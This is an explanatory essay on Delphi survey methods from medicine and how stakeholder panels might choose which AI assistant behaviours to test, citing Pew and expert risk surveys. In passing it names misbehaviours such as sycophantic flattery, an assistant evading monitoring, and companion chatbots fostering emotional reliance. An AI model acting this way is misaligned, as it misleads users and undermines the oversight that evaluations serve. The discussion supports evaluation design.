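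Sometimes patients and clinicians agree on what matters, but trials measure something else. *Improving the relevance and consistency of outcomes in comparative effectiveness research* (2016) gives the example of psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches of skin. In most psoriasis drug trials, the primary outcome is a clinician's judgement of how much skin is affected, which US regulators require. Patients, clinicians and insurers care more about where the patches are and how they affect a person's life. Something similar could happen in AI if users and safety researchers both wanted a test of flattery over long conversations, but developers kept reporting a short benchmark because their competitors did.

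In other projects the groups have agreed on most of the list. *Key patient-reported outcomes in children and adolescents* concerns inherited diseases in which substances build up in the body until they become toxic. Two stakeholder groups, one of them health care providers, rated 32 outcomes and agreed on whether to include or exclude 22 of them. The organisers took 17 outcomes to a final meeting, where participants accepted them all. Agreement may have been easier because the list contained only outcomes that patients would report themselves, and no measures such as blood test results, which doctors might value more than patients do.

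### What averages hide, and why some groups rate everything higher

Averaging everyone's ratings together can hide a disagreement. Patients and caregivers made up 17% of the dialysis panel and rated the ability to travel 0.9 points higher than professionals did. A single average over the whole panel would have been only about 0.15 points above the professionals' figure. Evangelidis and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing the two groups separately.

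Separate averages can still mislead when a group is divided. If half the users of a chat assistant give "refuses to discuss medication doses" a 9 and the other half give it a 3, the average is 6, which hides their disagreement over whether caution is a fault. The average would also be 6 if nobody felt strongly and everyone gave it a 6. A chart of how many people gave each score would show the difference. Professionals may be divided too, for instance between doctors and nurses.

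Comparing groups is also difficult because some give higher ratings to everything. Imagine that users give four behaviours average ratings of 9, 8, 8 and 7, while developers give them 7, 6, 6 and 5. Developers rate every behaviour two points lower, but both groups rank the behaviours in the same order and would test the same one first. With a cut-off at 7, users would keep all four behaviours and developers would keep one.

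People rate generously for various reasons. They give nothing up by scoring an item highly, so those who might suffer from the problems listed can reasonably call all of them critical. For example, the cancer patients in the question-order experiment by Brookes and colleagues rated nearly all the clinical items essential. People who know little about an item may give it a high score to be safe, whereas professionals are used to deciding what can wait. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), academic AI experts rated some AI topics as risky and others as safe, while the public rated most of them as fairly risky.

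Organisers can subtract each group's overall average before comparing items, which shows what each group cares about relative to everything else. They can also make participants rank the items. The dialysis survey did this in one question, and an outcome needed a good rank as well as high ratings. Neither method is right for every purpose. If users rate everything higher because they suffer more from every fault, subtracting the average removes a true difference, and the organisers should report the results both with and without the subtraction.

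### What worries the public and AI experts

The best comparison of the American public with AI experts is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the second half of 2024, it surveyed 5,410 US adults, weighted to represent the population, and 1,013 experts who lived in the United States and had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences. Pew found email addresses for 7,933 such experts and about 13% took part, so the expert results represent only those who replied.

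One question read, "When it comes to artificial intelligence (AI), how concerned are you about..." and listed seven things. The table gives the share of each group that was extremely or very concerned. Some entries are the sum of two rounded percentages, so they may be off by one percentage point.

| Concern | US adults | AI experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leading to job loss | 56% | 25% | 31 |
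| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| AI used to impersonate people | 78% | 65% | 13 |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% | 59% | 11 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% | 6 |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% | −4 |

The public was more worried than the experts about five of the seven items. On average, 63% of the public and 52% of the experts were highly concerned about an item, so about 11 points of each gap reflects a general difference in how worried the two groups are. After subtracting that difference, the groups hardly differ on impersonation or personal information, experts are relatively more concerned about bias and inaccuracy, and the public is still much more concerned about jobs. Impersonation, misuse of personal information and inaccurate information are the top three concerns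 for both groups, though in a different order.

Equal shares of the public and the experts were worried about bias, but among the experts, women were far more worried than men about bias, inaccurate information and the misuse of data. Other percentages in the survey imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men, so an expert panel with equal numbers of men and women would probably have been more worried about bias than the public was.

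This survey measures general attitudes, and most of its items are not behaviours of an AI system. A developer can test whether a chatbot gives inaccurate information or makes biased decisions, but no alignment evaluation can measure job loss. Developers can partly test for the loss of human connection, for instance by checking whether a companion chatbot discourages a user from seeing friends. People may also be very worried about something without wanting AI testers to work on it, perhaps because they think governments should handle it.

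Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 212 members of the public with 76 practitioners, meaning academics and industry professionals who work on AI. They collected the answers in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people exchange surveys. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the public group worked in technology. The two groups disagreed sharply about creativity, with 74% of the public but only 32% of practitioners strongly convinced that AI systems are incapable of it. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. In contrast, 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train models on public data without the copyright holders' consent.

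When people picked the areas in which AI does good or harm, the two groups produced similar rankings, although practitioners were more positive. Both were most negative about the reliability of information, and inaccurate information also ranked high in the Pew survey. But about half of Loakman and Lin's practitioners expected AI's future effect on society to be negative, compared with only 15% of the Pew experts. The two surveys differed in their questions, countries, dates and ways of finding experts. An organiser who surveys "experts" will get answers that depend a good deal on which ones reply. Like Pew, Loakman and Lin surveyed attitudes, and they did not ask what anyone should test.

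*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites another comparison, in which the American public considered large-scale risks to society both more likely and more damaging than AI experts did. This comparison is also about judgements of risk, but it separates likelihood from harm, which the Pew question combines.

### How experts rank risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest thing in AI to a core outcome survey. It reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 AI experts, run in late 2025. The experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 risks would be over the next five years, and rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. Each expert judged severity only for the risks they knew about.

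The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their averages ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. Their order means very little, because differences that small could easily come from which experts happened to rate which risk.

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most, and their choices varied widely. Only 26.8% of experts picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power followed with 23.5%, and disinformation with 22.1%. Random picks would have given each of the 24 risks 12.5%.

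Experts' rankings also depended on the question. Overreliance and unsafe use, the risk that people trust AI too much or use it in the wrong way, ranked eighth when experts chose their top concerns and twentieth when they rated severity. This may be partly because experts chose their top concerns from all 24 risks, including ones outside their field. The severity scale may also give little weight to harms that are common but individually small, since its top level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An alignment panel that used such a scale would probably also rank flattery and emotional reliance lower.

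This survey measures priorities among risks to society, including competition between developers, which testers can't examine a model for. The panel also had no separate group of ordinary users, although the experts judged users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable. The experts gave developers and governments most of the responsibility.

No published survey appears to have asked users, safety researchers and developers to rate the same list of model behaviours by how important it is to test them. OpenAI has compared public views with its Model Spec, but that exercise covered how models should behave rather than which behaviours to test. A suitable question would be something like "How important is it that testers check whether an assistant tells people what they want to hear?" Until someone asks it, we can only guess how far users and developers differ. Judging from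 the medical surveys and the Pew figures, the groups would probably agree on several of the highest-rated items, such as false information, and disagree more about items that affect daily life.

### Different values, information and exposure to harm

Two people may rate a behaviour differently because they know different facts, because only one of them would suffer from it, or because they care about different things. A survey can help reduce the first kind of disagreement, but it can do less about the second and very little about the third.

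The dialysis project has examples of all three. According to *The SONG HD Initiative*, an article about the project, patients said in interviews that they did not fully understand markers such as potassium, which kidney specialists value highly. An explanation might have changed their ratings. Patients also spent many hours attached to a machine, so they knew better than their doctors how hard it is to be unable to travel. They gave death a lower priority than doctors did because they lived with the possibility every day and cared more about the quality of the time they had left, a preference that medical facts could not prove wrong.

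For AI, differences in information are easiest to see in predictions. Pew Research Center found that 62% of experts and 33% of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, and that 51% of experts and 19% of the public thought AI would drive better than humans. The public more often expected losses for teachers, doctors and musicians, so it isn't gloomier than experts about everything. Better evidence about what AI can do might bring some of these forecasts closer together.

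Experts and the public probably disagree about job loss partly because they face different risks from AI. Pew Research Center found that 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them, while 24% of the public expected a benefit and 43% expected harm. Someone whose career depends on AI growing has less reason to fear it than someone whose employer might replace them with it. Developers can still learn from users' experience through a survey, if users explain in their comments what happened when an assistant encouraged a bad decision and developers read those comments before rating again.

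The disagreement over copyright looks more like one about values. Practitioners and the public may know the same facts about how companies collect data and still disagree about what a writer is owed. Loakman and Lin also point out that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, because easier access to data can help their careers. A person's rating seldom has a single cause, and people may not know their own reasons.

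Organisers could run a small experiment to find out how much of a gap in ratings comes from differences in information. Suppose users rate "evades monitoring" at 5 on average and safety researchers rate it at 8. The organisers show a randomly chosen half of the users a short explanation with an example. If those users then rate it at 7 on average while the others stay at 5, the explanation has closed two of the three points, and the last point must have some other source. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) took a related approach, asking 111 safety researchers, academics and industry professionals how familiar they were with safety research and how different arguments shifted their views. The survey covered beliefs about AI risk rather than choices of tests, but its questions could be adapted.

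Whoever writes the explanations can steer the result. In explaining how a model might evade monitoring, a safety researcher may stress what it could do once nobody was watching, while a developer may stress that evasion happens rarely and only in artificial tests, and both accounts could be accurate. Having people from each group approve the text would help. Giving researchers explanations would help too, because they may understand as little about what it is like to depend on a companion chatbot as users do about what a monitoring system does.

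When people understand the item and still disagree, more rounds of rating may only pressure the minority into giving in, so it makes sense to record the disagreement. *Standardised Outcomes in Nephrology*, the protocol for a sister project on kidney patients who don't need dialysis, has a "middle tier" for outcomes that are critically important to some stakeholder groups and that some trials should report. An AI panel could treat emotional reliance the same way if users rated it critical and developers did not. It would then be a required measure in evaluations of companion chatbots but not of coding agents.

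## Who sits on the panel and how that changes the result

When stakeholder groups want different things measured, the result of a survey depends on how many people from each group take part and whether the organisers pool their ratings. Williamson and colleagues describe two main arrangements. Organisers can put everyone on a single panel and ignore which group each rating came from, or they can treat each group as its own panel and analyse its ratings separately.

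### One panel or several

A project on chronic gout, a painful joint disease, used a single panel of 26 rheumatologists and three industry representatives. Williamson and colleagues give it as an example of imbalance, because the rheumatologists' opinions were bound to dominate. If such a panel accepted any outcome that at least 70% of its members (21 of 29) rated critical, the rheumatologists could pass one over the objections of all three industry representatives, who would need 18 rheumatologists to agree with them to pass one of their own. A panel of 26 safety researchers and three chatbot users would have the same problem, even though its organisers could truthfully report that they had consulted users.

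The study of children with cleft palate and fluid in the middle ear went to the other extreme and treated eight stakeholder groups as eight panels. Separate panels make disagreements visible, but organisers then need a rule for combining the groups' results. Williamson and colleagues recommend separate panels wherever groups are likely to disagree. If a group is very small and its members probably think much like another group, organisers can merge the two, provided they decide this before seeing any ratings.

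Many organisers neither balance the groups nor report them separately. Niederberger and Sonnberger (2025), in *The participation of lifeworld experts in Delphi processes*, examined 100 health studies from 2019 to 2021 that had patients on the panel. Other experts clearly outnumbered patients in 54 of them, and the numbers were roughly equal in only 13. Only 26 gave results for each group, and none reported weighting the answers to make up for a group's small size. Niederberger and Sonnberger warn of "pseudo-participation", in which patients take part but their views are lost in the totals. They add that this can also happen, for instance, if patients don't understand the questions or defer to people with more status.

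### How many people a panel needs

Organisers of a Delphi survey choose the number of participants by judgement, based on how many suitable people exist, what the organisers can afford and how wide a range of experience they want. For a clinical trial, statisticians usually do a power calculation, which shows how many patients the trial needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. A Delphi survey has no treatment effect to detect, and its participants are rarely a random sample of any population. Williamson and colleagues cite one survey of 12 acupuncturists and another of 174 children's rheumatologists. *A core outcome set of patient-reported experience measures for primary care* describes a typical target of 25 people in each of three groups.

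Chance affects which items a panel of 25 accepts. Suppose the organisers draw 25 users at random and accept an item if at least 70% of them, meaning 18 people, rate it critical. An item that 60% of all users consider critical would pass about 15% of the time, and one that 80% consider critical would fail about 11% of the time. On a list of 50 items, a few decisions could easily depend on who happened to be drawn. With 400 randomly drawn users, such errors would almost disappear.

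An AI project could recruit 400 users far more easily than a project on a rare disease could recruit 400 patients. But a larger panel only reduces random sampling error. If most volunteers are enthusiasts who use a chatbot all day, a panel of 4,000 will represent ordinary users no better than a panel of 40.

### How membership changes the ratings

*The importance of stakeholder selection in core outcome set development* (Avery, Chalmers and colleagues, 2015) compared how patients, nurses and doctors rated the same 68 items. The table shows the share of items each group rated essential.

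| Items | Patients (115 people) | Nurses (17) | Doctors (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 78% | 69% | 38% |
| Outcomes that patients report themselves | 61% | 80% | 21% |
| Adverse events | 100% | 46% | 58% |

The organisers would have concluded that health professionals see little need for patients' own reports if they had surveyed only doctors, and that professionals value these reports even more than patients do if they had surveyed only nurses. Doctors rated more of the adverse events essential than nurses did, so they weren't simply stricter about everything. Seventeen nurses are too few to show what nurses in general think, but a gap of 80% to 21% is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

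"Developers" could be just as mixed a group. Engineers who train a model and staff who read customers' complaints see different faults, even at the same company. If AI companies resemble hospitals in this respect, the complaints staff might side with users on flattery and emotional reliance, and a panel that invited only engineers would miss their view.

People's ratings can also depend on who else is on the panel. In *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings*, Campbell and colleagues (1999) asked health care managers and family doctors in the United Kingdom to rate 240 possible indicators of primary care quality. The managers gave significantly higher ratings than the doctors. After the first round, the researchers randomly assigned participants to mixed panels, whose members saw everyone's results, or to panels that saw only their own profession's results. In the second round,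 the ratings of people on mixed panels shifted under the influence of the other profession. Because the assignment was random, the type of panel must have caused the shift.

Some differences between participants matter less than others. Alkhaffaf, Metryka and colleagues (2021), in *How are trial outcomes prioritised by stakeholders from different regions?*, analysed a survey on stomach cancer surgery with 952 participants from 55 countries. Patients, surgeons and nurses agreed to include 13 outcomes and exclude 13, which left 31 undecided. Within each group, responses varied little by region, national income or personal characteristics such as a patient's age or a surgeon's experience.

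That conclusion depends on what counts as variation. Alkhaffaf and colleagues looked mainly for outcomes that one subgroup would include and another would exclude. A subgroup would include an outcome if at least 70% of its members rated it critical, and exclude it only if fewer than half did. Overall quality of life was critical to 79% of Western patients and 56% of Eastern ones, while having to switch from keyhole to open surgery was critical to 54% of Western patients and 82% of Eastern ones. In both cases, one group would include the outcome and the other would neither include nor exclude it, so the difference doesn't count. With only 39 Eastern patients, some of these gaps may be chance. No subgroup of patients would have excluded any of the 13 agreed outcomes, so the core of the list seems fairly secure.

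An AI project should be cautious about relying on this result. Bleeding after an operation is bad in every country, but people in different countries may well disagree about whether an assistant should contradict its user, discuss religion or encourage someone to leave a marriage. Organisers would have to recruit in several countries and languages to find out.

### Recruitment and dropout

The stomach cancer project recruited participants through medical congresses, patient groups, charities and social media, and members of its international working group recruited more locally. Patient groups are a quick way to reach people with direct experience of an illness, but their members are probably better informed and more involved than most patients. Patients who are very ill or want to forget the disease are less likely to join.

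Users of chat assistants have no comparable network of charities. Consumer organisations, parents' groups and digital rights campaigners could pass on an invitation, but many of the people they reach would already have a grievance or a cause. Developers could contact a random sample of their customers, which would be much more representative, but the organisers would then depend on a company with an interest in the result to draw the sample honestly. A safer method would be to have a survey firm sample the whole population and identify the users, which would also reach people who don't use AI.

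Online surveys are less of a problem for chatbot users than for dialysis patients, because chatbot users are all online already. But they are a poor way to reach people who don't use AI but are affected by it, such as an elderly man whose application for a loan or a flat goes through an automated system. The organisers should offer those people a telephone interview or a paper form.

A balanced panel can become unbalanced if some groups drop out more than others between rounds. In the stomach cancer survey, 23% of surgeons, 31% of patients and 44% of nurses dropped out after the first round. Surgeons' share of the participants rose from 47% at the start to 52% at the end, while nurses' share fell from 25% to 20%. Among surgeons whose region was known, 16% of those in Western countries dropped out, compared with 33% of those in Eastern countries. Williamson and colleagues suggest that about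 80% of each group should normally respond, and none of the three groups reached that level.

Unequal numbers matter less if the organisers analyse each group separately. A more serious problem arises when the people who leave a group disagree with those who stay. Williamson and colleagues point out that participants who learn they are in a minority may be more likely to drop out. Suppose 60 of 100 users rate an item critical in the first round, then five of those 60 drop out, along with 20 of the other 40. Even if nobody changes a rating, 55 of the remaining 75 users, or 73%, now rate the item critical, which is enough to pass a 70% threshold.

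Organisers can check whether the people who left held different views from those who stayed by comparing the two groups' first-round ratings. Comparing item by item is better than comparing overall averages, which may hide differences if those who left rated some items higher and others lower. With a long list, though, some items will differ by chance. Organisers could also recalculate the result using each missing person's last rating. If an item passes only when those ratings are left out, organisers should take it to the consensus meeting as unresolved.

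### The survey of 272 AI experts

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts for their AI risk survey through four channels: a database they had compiled from conference attendees, authors and professional referrals; recommendations from participants; an open self-nomination form; and professional networks. They invited 826 people through the database and recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. About two-fifths of the panel seem to have come through the other two channels, for which nobody can calculate a response rate. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts.

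Panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America and 68% were men. Of the 272 members, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, perhaps helped by a questionnaire that filled in their earlier answers. Many also became co-authors of the paper. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so a somewhat different group of 34 to 163 people judged each risk.

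The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. Five risks stayed above 10% even if everyone took practical and affordable precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

The entry rules are also why the panel had no group of ordinary users, although it judged users and other affected people the most vulnerable. Most of the experts presumably use AI, and some may have been harmed by it, but Saeri and colleagues chose them for their professional knowledge. That is a reasonable basis for estimating the chance of a cyberattack, but a weaker one for judging who is vulnerable. It would be weaker still for deciding what to test, since that depends on what people want protection from as well as on what is likely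 to happen.

Saeri and colleagues also used a single panel and combined its members' answers. People from AI laboratories, universities, governments and civil society could all qualify. If laboratory staff judged some risks to be milder than academics did, the published averages would not show it.

### A health chatbot survey with a developer on the research team

In *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to the task of choosing what to evaluate. They ran a two-round Delphi survey in China to decide how to judge chatbots that give medical advice. They organised their draft list around the concerns of health professionals, patients and regulators, but everyone on the panel was a professional. Sixteen experts took part in the first round and 15 in the second, most of them from hospitals, universities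 and research institutes. Each needed five years' experience and either a postgraduate degree or a professional title of at least middle rank.

The final list has 28 indicators under three headings. Liao and colleagues had the experts compare the headings in pairs and used the comparisons to calculate weights of 48% for ethics and compliance, 41% for the ability to conduct a consultation, and 11% for user experience. They suggest that user experience came last because the products are at an early stage. Another possible reason is that the panel had no patients to argue for it, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

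The experts also agreed less than the paper suggests. Liao and colleagues report a high level of agreement because Kendall's W, which measures how similarly people rank a set of items, was statistically significant. Significance here only means that the experts agreed more than people answering at random would. W runs from 0 to 1, and for importance it was 0.13 in the second round. With 15 experts, that is an average correlation of only about 0.07 between two experts' rankings. Agreement was low partly because the experts rated almost every item close to the maximum, which left little difference between items to agree on.

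ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has a health business called Xiaohe that offers a chatbot of this kind, and some of the paper's authors worked there. No company appears among the panel's employers, so the developer's influence came through the research team. Two of the team's seven members worked in the health chatbot industry. The team drafted the indicators, chose the experts and decided what to do with their answers. In the first round, the experts gave data and system security an average importance of 4.94 out of 5, and no individual indicator scored higher. The team then deleted this indicator, saying it concerned the underlying model and was not a main focus of the assessment. The team may have had good technical reasons, and nothing indicates a commercial motive. But a developer that has no vote can still strongly affect the list if its staff help write and edit it.

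*Developing a Service Quality Index System for AI Health Care Chatbots* describes a similar survey, also with an all-Chinese panel of experts. It acknowledges that the experts' familiarity with health care chatbots may have affected their choices, and that users have not yet evaluated the index.

### Groups for an alignment panel

A panel on chat assistants for everyday advice would need at least five groups. Definitions from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website of the 272-expert survey, help to separate them. Users are people who use or rely on AI systems without significantly modifying them, and affected stakeholders are people whom AI decisions or outputs affect indirectly.

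| Group | What its members are likely to know best | Who could easily be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Users | What an assistant does to them over months of use | People who tried it and gave up |
| Affected people who are not users | What it is like to be on the receiving end of AI advice | People who don't know that AI was involved |
| Safety researchers | Faults that users rarely notice, such as evading monitoring | Researchers outside a few well-known organisations |
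| Domain experts, such as doctors and lawyers | When a convincing answer is wrong or dangerous | Those who avoid AI altogether |
| Developers | How their systems behave in use and what a test would cost | Small companies |

The second group might include a woman whose husband asks a chatbot how to win their arguments, or a teacher who marks essays that a chatbot wrote. They could rate flattery as a much more serious fault than the user does. The wife, for example, has to live with the consequences of the chatbot telling her husband he is right, even if he enjoys hearing it.

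Some people will fit more than one group. A safety researcher at OpenAI could count as a researcher or a developer, and nearly everyone on the panel will be a user. The organisers should assign people to groups before the survey and put anyone who works for a developer in the developers' group. Otherwise, a company could gain influence by having its employees join as researchers. The organisers must also decide where to place a business that builds a customer service bot on someone else's model. MIT's definitions put such companies in a separate category, "deployers".

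The groups need not be the same size. Williamson and colleagues suggest that patients should be the main stakeholders for an operation intended to improve body image, and users of a companion chatbot have a similar claim. *Codeveloping a Set of Quality of Care Indicators*, a plan for a panel on the care of people with several long-term illnesses, reserves at least half of about 15 places for patients, caregivers and community partners. For a panel on hacking by coding agents, safety researchers and security specialists would have a stronger case for holding the majority.

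### Should developers vote on the tests they will face?

Developers hold most of the data on how people use their systems, and they often learn of a new fault months before the public does. They would also have to run many of the tests, and might be more willing if they had helped choose them. Medicine has some precedent for including industry. Williamson and colleagues list it among the possible stakeholders, and OMERACT has long included it in its work on arthritis.

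The argument against letting developers vote is that they have a direct interest in the result. A company that knows its model flatters people has a reason to rate flattery as unimportant. An anonymous survey makes this harder to detect, because nobody can connect the rating with the company. Votes from one company may also not be independent, so 20 employees could amount to one opinion counted 20 times. If an item needs the approval of every group, developers can veto any test they dislike.

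Competition between companies offers only limited protection. Anthropic and OpenAI might each vote for tests that the other's models fail, but all developers share an interest in avoiding tests that are expensive or make the whole industry look bad. A test of whether models encourage people to use a product more than they want to might get little support from any of the companies.

Other groups have conflicts of interest too. Williamson and colleagues warn about people who developed a measurement instrument or whose work focuses on one outcome. A safety researcher who has spent three years on a sycophancy benchmark would gain citations and perhaps funding if the panel chose to include sycophancy. This conflict is usually smaller than a developer's, because the researcher has no product that could fail the test, but everyone on the panel should declare such interests.

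One compromise would limit developers to advice on feasibility. Williamson and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for methodologists, who may help decide how to measure an outcome but not what to measure. Developers would explain which tests are possible, what each would cost and what access it would need, and the other groups would vote on which behaviours matter. This keeps the choice of outcome separate from the choice of instrument, but developers could still eliminate a test by calling it impossible. Independent evaluators should therefore be able to dispute their reasons.

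Developers can also contribute more than cost estimates. They may know of a harmful behaviour that nobody else has noticed, so they should be free to propose items and present evidence. The organisers should probably let them rate the whole list as a separate group and publish their ratings, but not count those ratings when deciding what goes on the list. Readers could then see where developers disagree with everyone else. The main risk is that companies will ignore a list they had no vote on. If no regulator or large customer requires the tests, the organisers may have to give developers a vote to get their cooperation. In that case, the organisers should limit the number of voters from each company and publish the result with and without the developers' votes.

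### Panels simulated by language models

Recruiting five groups is slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced the people with language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used 50 virtual experts in 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst, all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a fully automated survey for estimating risks, in which a model also acts as the mediator, summarising the answers between rounds. Each virtual expert has a persona, a written description of the person it is meant to represent, and the personas are supposed to provide the range of views of a human panel.

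Giving language models different expert personas may not add much diversity of judgment to a panel. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tested personas drawn from real experts' doctoral theses and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from about 0.68 to 0.90 when one model answered with different personas, but only from about 0.48 to 0.64 when different models used the same persona. The choice of model therefore made more difference than the choice of persona. Simulated debates matched the human experts' consensus slightly less often with personas (47.6% of cases) than without them (52.1%).

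Simulated panels also tend to agree too easily. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* describes a rerun of a pathology survey with three older models, each of which reached consensus on more of the 180 questions than the human experts had. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and gave each person a simulated counterpart that started from the same answer. About a fifth of the people had never posted a message, whereas the models nearly always did, so Shao ran two further analyses to make the comparison fairer, one of which matched the groups on participation. In both, the simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, but greater consensus did not go with greater accuracy.

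A panel of models from several companies would avoid relying on one model's opinions, but its disagreements may not resemble those between people. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models answered security surveys in place of six human experts. The models seldom converged with each other and matched the humans only weakly. They also often changed their answers from one run to the next, so some of the disagreement on such a panel would be random.

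These experiments used different tasks and models, and newer models may imitate people better. None of the experiments had models imitate users rating alignment tests. In that task, a simulated user may also share the developer's view of what counts as a fault, because developers train their models to behave in ways they approve of. A model that tends to flatter people could be a poor judge of how much flattery matters. Even if a simulation were accurate, the organisers could confirm this only by surveying real users, and they would have to repeat the survey whenever opinions or models changed.

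In *PSI-Delphi*, Khan and Prithula had three models from different companies rate how strongly people, data and institutions deserve protection in education. They present their method as an aid to early planning, not a replacement for human experts. An alignment project could use models in a similarly limited way, for tasks that don't depend on models accurately predicting what users want. Before inviting anyone, the organisers could have models fill in the questionnaire as simulated participants to find ambiguous items, or generate thousands of artificial ratings to see how much the final list would change if participants dropped out.

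## What happens when participants see each other's ratings

Participants in a Delphi survey have contact with each other only through the summary sent out between rounds, so the organisers control what each group learns about the others. In randomised trials, the kind of feedback people received has affected which items stayed on the list. It is much harder to tell whether people changed their ratings because they had learned something or because they were going along with the others.

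### What a participant sees in round two

Participants usually see their own earlier rating next to a summary of everyone else's. The summary may be an average, the percentage who rated the item critical, or a chart of how many people chose each score. MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, in *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, list three ways to divide up the results: showing participants only their own stakeholder group's ratings, each group's ratings separately, or one figure for all groups combined.

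Suppose 80 of 100 users and 5 of 25 developers rate "tells people what they want to hear, even when the evidence points the other way" as critical.

| Feedback | What a user sees | What a developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Own group only | 80% of users | 20% of developers |
| Each group separately | 80% of users, 20% of developers | 80% of users, 20% of developers |
| All combined | 68% of participants | 68% of participants |

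With combined feedback, a developer learns that most of the panel disagrees with her, but not that the disagreement comes from users. The combined figure also depends on the size of each group. With 25 users and 100 developers, each split in the same proportions as before, it would be 32%.

### Three trials in surgery

*Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) compared showing participants only their own group's ratings with showing them both groups' ratings separately. The trials ran inside three surveys of patients and health professionals, on colorectal cancer surgery, breast reconstruction and oesophageal cancer surgery. The oesophageal survey was about what surgeons should tell patients before an operation, and the other two were about trial outcomes. Each survey had two rounds, and a computer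 randomly assigned the feedback each person received in the second.

The researchers measured agreement as the share of items that patients and professionals either both kept or both dropped. After the first round of the colorectal survey, for example, both groups kept 15 items, both dropped 47, and they disagreed about 31, so agreement was 67%.

| Survey | People in round two | Agreement after round one | Final agreement, own-group feedback | Final agreement, feedback from both groups |
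|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal | 164 | 67% | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 259 | 91% | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal | 252 | 67% | 65% | 78% |

The relevant comparison is between the last two columns. An item needed more votes to be kept in the second round than in the first, so the drop from 91% to 82% in the breast survey doesn't mean that feedback made the groups agree less.

In all three surveys, patients and professionals agreed more often when they had seen each other's ratings. The differences are 9, 12 and 13 percentage points, but in the colorectal and breast surveys each difference amounts to only four items. The oesophageal figures are harder to compare because people who received own-group feedback rated only the items their own group had kept. Their 65% agreement covers 29 items, while the 78% agreement with feedback from both groups covers 51. On the 29 items that everyone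 rated, the average gap between patients and professionals was 0.40 points with own-group feedback and 0.23 with feedback from both, so the result doesn't depend only on the unequal lists.

Most of the extra agreement was about which items to drop. In the colorectal survey, patients and professionals both kept ten items whichever feedback they saw, but the number both dropped rose from 20 to 24. In the breast survey, the number both kept rose from 16 to 17, and the number both dropped rose from 12 to 15. If an AI project showed users and developers each other's ratings, items that only one group cared about might also drop off the list.

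Seeing the other group's ratings did not make participants change their own more often. With either kind of feedback, participants changed about half their ratings, except for the oesophageal professionals, who changed more than three-quarters. The average size of the changes was also similar. The other group's ratings therefore seem to have affected the direction of the changes.

In the first round, patients gave one colorectal item, passing blood, an average rating of 7, and professionals gave it 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who saw only other patients' ratings called it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' ratings. Seeing the professionals' lower ratings seems to have dissuaded some patients from calling it essential.

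But the result was the opposite for another item in the same survey. Professionals rated lymph node harvest, the number of lymph nodes a surgeon removes for examination, higher than patients did (8 against 7). Seeing the professionals' scores should have raised patients' ratings, but only 56% of the patients who saw them called the item essential, compared with 74% of those who didn't. Each group had just over 40 patients, so chance will sometimes produce gaps this large. Patients' second-round ratings differed significantly between the two kinds of feedback on 4 of the 46 items, and chance would produce about two. The overall pattern across the three surveys is better evidence than either example.

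### A trial that found no difference

MacLennan and colleagues tested all three kinds of feedback in a survey on prostate cancer, with 79 outcomes and 158 people in the second round. Patients and professionals agreed on 92% of outcomes when they saw only their own group's ratings and on 90% when they saw each group's ratings separately. For combined feedback, the paper gives 84% in one place and 87% in another. There is no sign in these figures that feedback from the other group increased agreement.

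A likely reason is that there was hardly any disagreement to resolve. Before anyone saw feedback, agreement was already 91% among the people who would see their own group's ratings and 90% among those who would see both groups' ratings. At 90%, the groups disagree about only eight of the 79 outcomes. Feedback can't do much about some of those, because they will be borderline cases in which a few votes decide the result.

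High initial agreement may not fully explain this, though, because the breast survey also started at 91% and still favoured feedback from both groups. The prostate trial was small, with about 16 professionals receiving each kind of feedback, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Before they had any results, MacLennan, Lam and Williamson (2015) had warned in *Are patients and health care professionals influenced by each other's' opinions* that, for both of these reasons, a null result would not show that the methods were equivalent.

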